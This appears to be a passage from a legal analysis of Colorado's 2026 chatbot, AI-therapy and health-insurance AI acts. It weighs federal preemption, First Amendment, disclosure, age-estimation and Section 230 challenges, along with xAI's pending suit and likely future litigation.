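The chatbot act's annual reporting requirement is more vulnerable to federal preemption. Operators must report how their safeguards work for adults as well as minors, which looks like a requirement to disclose risks, and an operator such as OpenAI is also a developer. Colorado would argue that the act regulates the company for offering a chatbot to consumers, regardless of who built the model.

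On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption," under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand. Her proposal will have a better chance in the House once Democrats take control in January, but Trump could still veto it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but make a federal standard possible. At the end of November 2026, the federal campaign against state AI laws still consisted mainly of the order, the March proposal and the draft FTC statement. None is a statute, and none by itself stops Colorado from enforcing its acts.

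### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment is a more immediate threat to the chatbot act than Congress is. NetChoice's *Comments for the Record on Colorado's Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) called the rule on simulated emotional dependence "blatantly content-based." If a court agreed that the rule restricts protected speech because of its content, Colorado would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state would have to show that it has a compelling reason for the rule and that nothing less restrictive would work.

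NetChoice has a serious point that the rule makes operators judge a reply by what it conveys, such as loneliness when a minor logs off. Minors also have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and dismissed the state's studies because they showed correlation, not causation. Colorado has better evidence than California had, since a randomized trial found that relationship-seeking chatbots increase attachment. But the participants were adults and the effects were modest, which would matter to a judge who followed *Brown* closely.

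The state can reply that a chatbot's output is not speech in the constitutional sense, because nobody decides to say it. A federal judge in Florida gave that argument some support in May 2025, in a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, by declining at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But the ruling is weak authority for Colorado because the judge left the question open and let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and the parties settled before an appeals court could consider it.

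Courts are unlikely to leave chatbot output wholly unprotected, because a state could then forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. Colorado has a stronger argument if it accepts that much output is protected and defends the rule as a limit on a sales technique that companies use to keep children on their products. NetChoice itself offers a version of the rule that it could more easily accept. It distinguishes replies that discourage a minor's real relationships, claim exclusivity or "penalize disengagement" from ordinary memory and personalization. Colorado could use its regulations to limit the rule to such replies and still address most of what worried its legislators.

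The rule on sexual content is easier to defend, because the Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep some sexual material from minors even when adults have a right to it. That power covers material that is obscene for minors, a category that excludes work of serious value to them. A filter that also blocked discussion of a sexual scene in an assigned novel would be harder to defend. Perhaps with such cases in mind, legislators added a clause saying that the act does not authorize content moderation practices "inconsistent with the United States constitution," according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. The clause gives judges a reason to read a doubtful rule narrowly, though it cannot make an invalid rule valid.

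The therapy act's limits on companies should survive a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment does not protect false commercial claims, such as calling an unlicensed product a licensed therapist. Therapists have a somewhat better argument since *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which the Supreme Court treated talk therapy as speech and sided with a Colorado counselor against the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. But that ban allowed counselors to express one view and forbade another, while the therapy act's limits depend on whether the therapist takes part, regardless of the view the AI expresses. The health insurance act restricts almost no speech.

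### Notices, reports and age estimates

A state can more easily require a business to disclose facts about its product than restrict what the business says. Courts ask whether the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and whether it burdens the business too much. A notice that the user is talking to AI is clearly factual.

In November 2025 a federal judge in Denver temporarily blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to show minors warnings about the effects of social media on their health. Researchers dispute those effects, so the companies could argue that the state was making them express its opinion. A requirement to disclose that a chatbot is a chatbot is more neutral, because no operator can plausibly dispute that fact.

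The attorney general could still weaken his case with detailed disclosure requirements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California disclosure rule partly because its type-size and translation requirements could drown out a speaker's own message. A company could cite *NIFLA* against the August draft's size rule for permanent disclaimers, and the state would gain little from keeping that rule.

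The annual report is more open to a free-speech challenge than the notices are. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to speak on contested subjects. A count of crisis referrals is not an opinion, but the August draft would also require an account of how a chatbot recognizes figurative talk about death, which comes closer to one. The appeals court's rulings do not bind courts in Colorado, but judges there would read its decision. The same court is now considering a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A trial judge denied xAI's request to block that law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

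NetChoice argues that courts have "repeatedly enjoined" age verification laws, citing its own cases in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana. The list omits that in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Two months earlier, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court had upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check that visitors are adults.

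Colorado's requirement falls between those laws. It covers every conversation on a general assistant, most of which have nothing to do with sex, so *Paxton* does not settle the matter. But it only requires companies to estimate a user's age, not to turn anyone away. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager keeps most of the service, so the burden is much smaller than being locked out of a social network.

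NetChoice wants the state to accept a user's own statement of age unless the company has willfully ignored evidence against it. The August draft does not allow this, and its continuing checks on what users write would give a judge more reason to find that the state is burdening adults' private conversations. A court may wait to decide the question until the rules are final. In 2025 a federal appeals court did so with the age provisions of a California law on social media feeds, because they were not yet in effect and the state was still writing its rules.

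### Immunity for online platforms

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It overrides inconsistent state laws, so people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post.

A chatbot operator has a much weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because its own system composes the reply and the law does not cover information that a company creates or helps to develop. The company can argue that the model learned from other people's writing and responded to the user's prompt, but a dictionary editor also learns from other people's writing and is still the author of the definitions. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Florida judge to dismiss the case against it, which suggests that its lawyers thought the argument was weak.

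The defense is stronger where users create characters for others to talk to. If a user names a character "Licensed Therapist" and writes its description, the operator could claim immunity for displaying the user's words. It could not so easily claim immunity for the character's replies. The attorney general's draft rule on profile names is therefore open to a challenge that the rest of the act mostly avoids, because duties to show a notice, estimate ages or have a crisis protocol do not depend on treating the operator as the publisher of someone else's words.

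### xAI's suit against the earlier law

The federal government has joined a company in challenging only one Colorado AI law, the general act of 2024. xAI sued on April 9, 2026. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) lists four constitutional grounds for the suit: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the act's provisions on algorithmic discrimination would force it to rebuild its models to express views the state preferred.

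The Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month. It argued that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but allowed some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This was the first time the administration had gone to court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

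No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. The April 27 order that halted enforcement granted a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Attorney General Weiser, who all expected the legislature to change the law, which it did within three weeks. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit was still pending and enforcement still suspended in early October, but it is a weak source and misdescribes the ADMT Act. Broadband Breakfast's account from late November mentions no ruling either.

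The suit does not challenge any of the three acts. It mainly objects to discrimination provisions, which the chatbot and therapy acts do not contain. The health insurance act's only such provision bans uses that are already illegal. Snell & Wilmer wrote in June that the therapy and health insurance acts would proceed "completely unaffected." The firm did not discuss the chatbot act, whose position is a little more complicated.

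In the joint request, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law, or "any legislation replacing or amending" it, until his office had finished writing rules. The ADMT Act plainly replaces the 2024 law. The chatbot act is on an unrelated subject, but the legislature put it in part 17 of the Consumer Protection Act, a part created by the 2024 law, and the Attorney General's website describes the act as amending that part. If the state sued an operator in January, the operator could argue that Weiser's promise covers the chatbot act too.

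That argument is probably wrong. The parties were discussing the legislature's plans to fix a law on discrimination, and nothing suggests that they had chatbots in mind. The argument would also matter little in practice once the attorney general adopted final rules, because he is writing one set for both acts. It could matter for a few months if the rules are late.

Adopting the rules may also restart the xAI case, since it would remove the reason for the pause. The company would then have to challenge the ADMT Act, which no longer contains the duty it attacked most strongly. A ruling could still affect the chatbot act as a precedent. If a federal court in Colorado held that an AI model's output is its developer's speech, chatbot operators would cite the decision against the act. xAI would be among them, because its chatbot Grok offers companion characters.

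### Has anyone sued over the three acts?

Nobody appears to have challenged any of the three acts in court as of early December 2026, though the therapy act has been in force since August. NetChoice has already set out the arguments that it or its members would use against the chatbot act, and it often sues over state internet laws, so a case is fairly likely.

Anyone who sues now to block the act before it applies will have already waited a long time, and a Minnesota case shows the risk of delay. xAI sued on July 27 over the state's nudification ban, which took effect on August 1 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused an emergency order on July 31 and a longer one on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also found that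 the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state," as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. xAI has appealed.

Polis signed the chatbot act on May 29, so a company that sued in December would have waited more than six months. It would have a better excuse than xAI had, because the attorney general was still changing the rules that determine how much the act requires. A judge might accept that excuse for the parts of the act that depend on the rules, but it would be a poor excuse for waiting to challenge the ban on simulated emotional dependence, whose text has been public since May.

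Colorado's next attorney general, Jena Griswold, would defend the act in such a case. Voters elected Griswold, now the secretary of state, on November 3, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She could narrow the act's broadest rules to make it easier to defend, or keep them and let a court decide how much the state may regulate.
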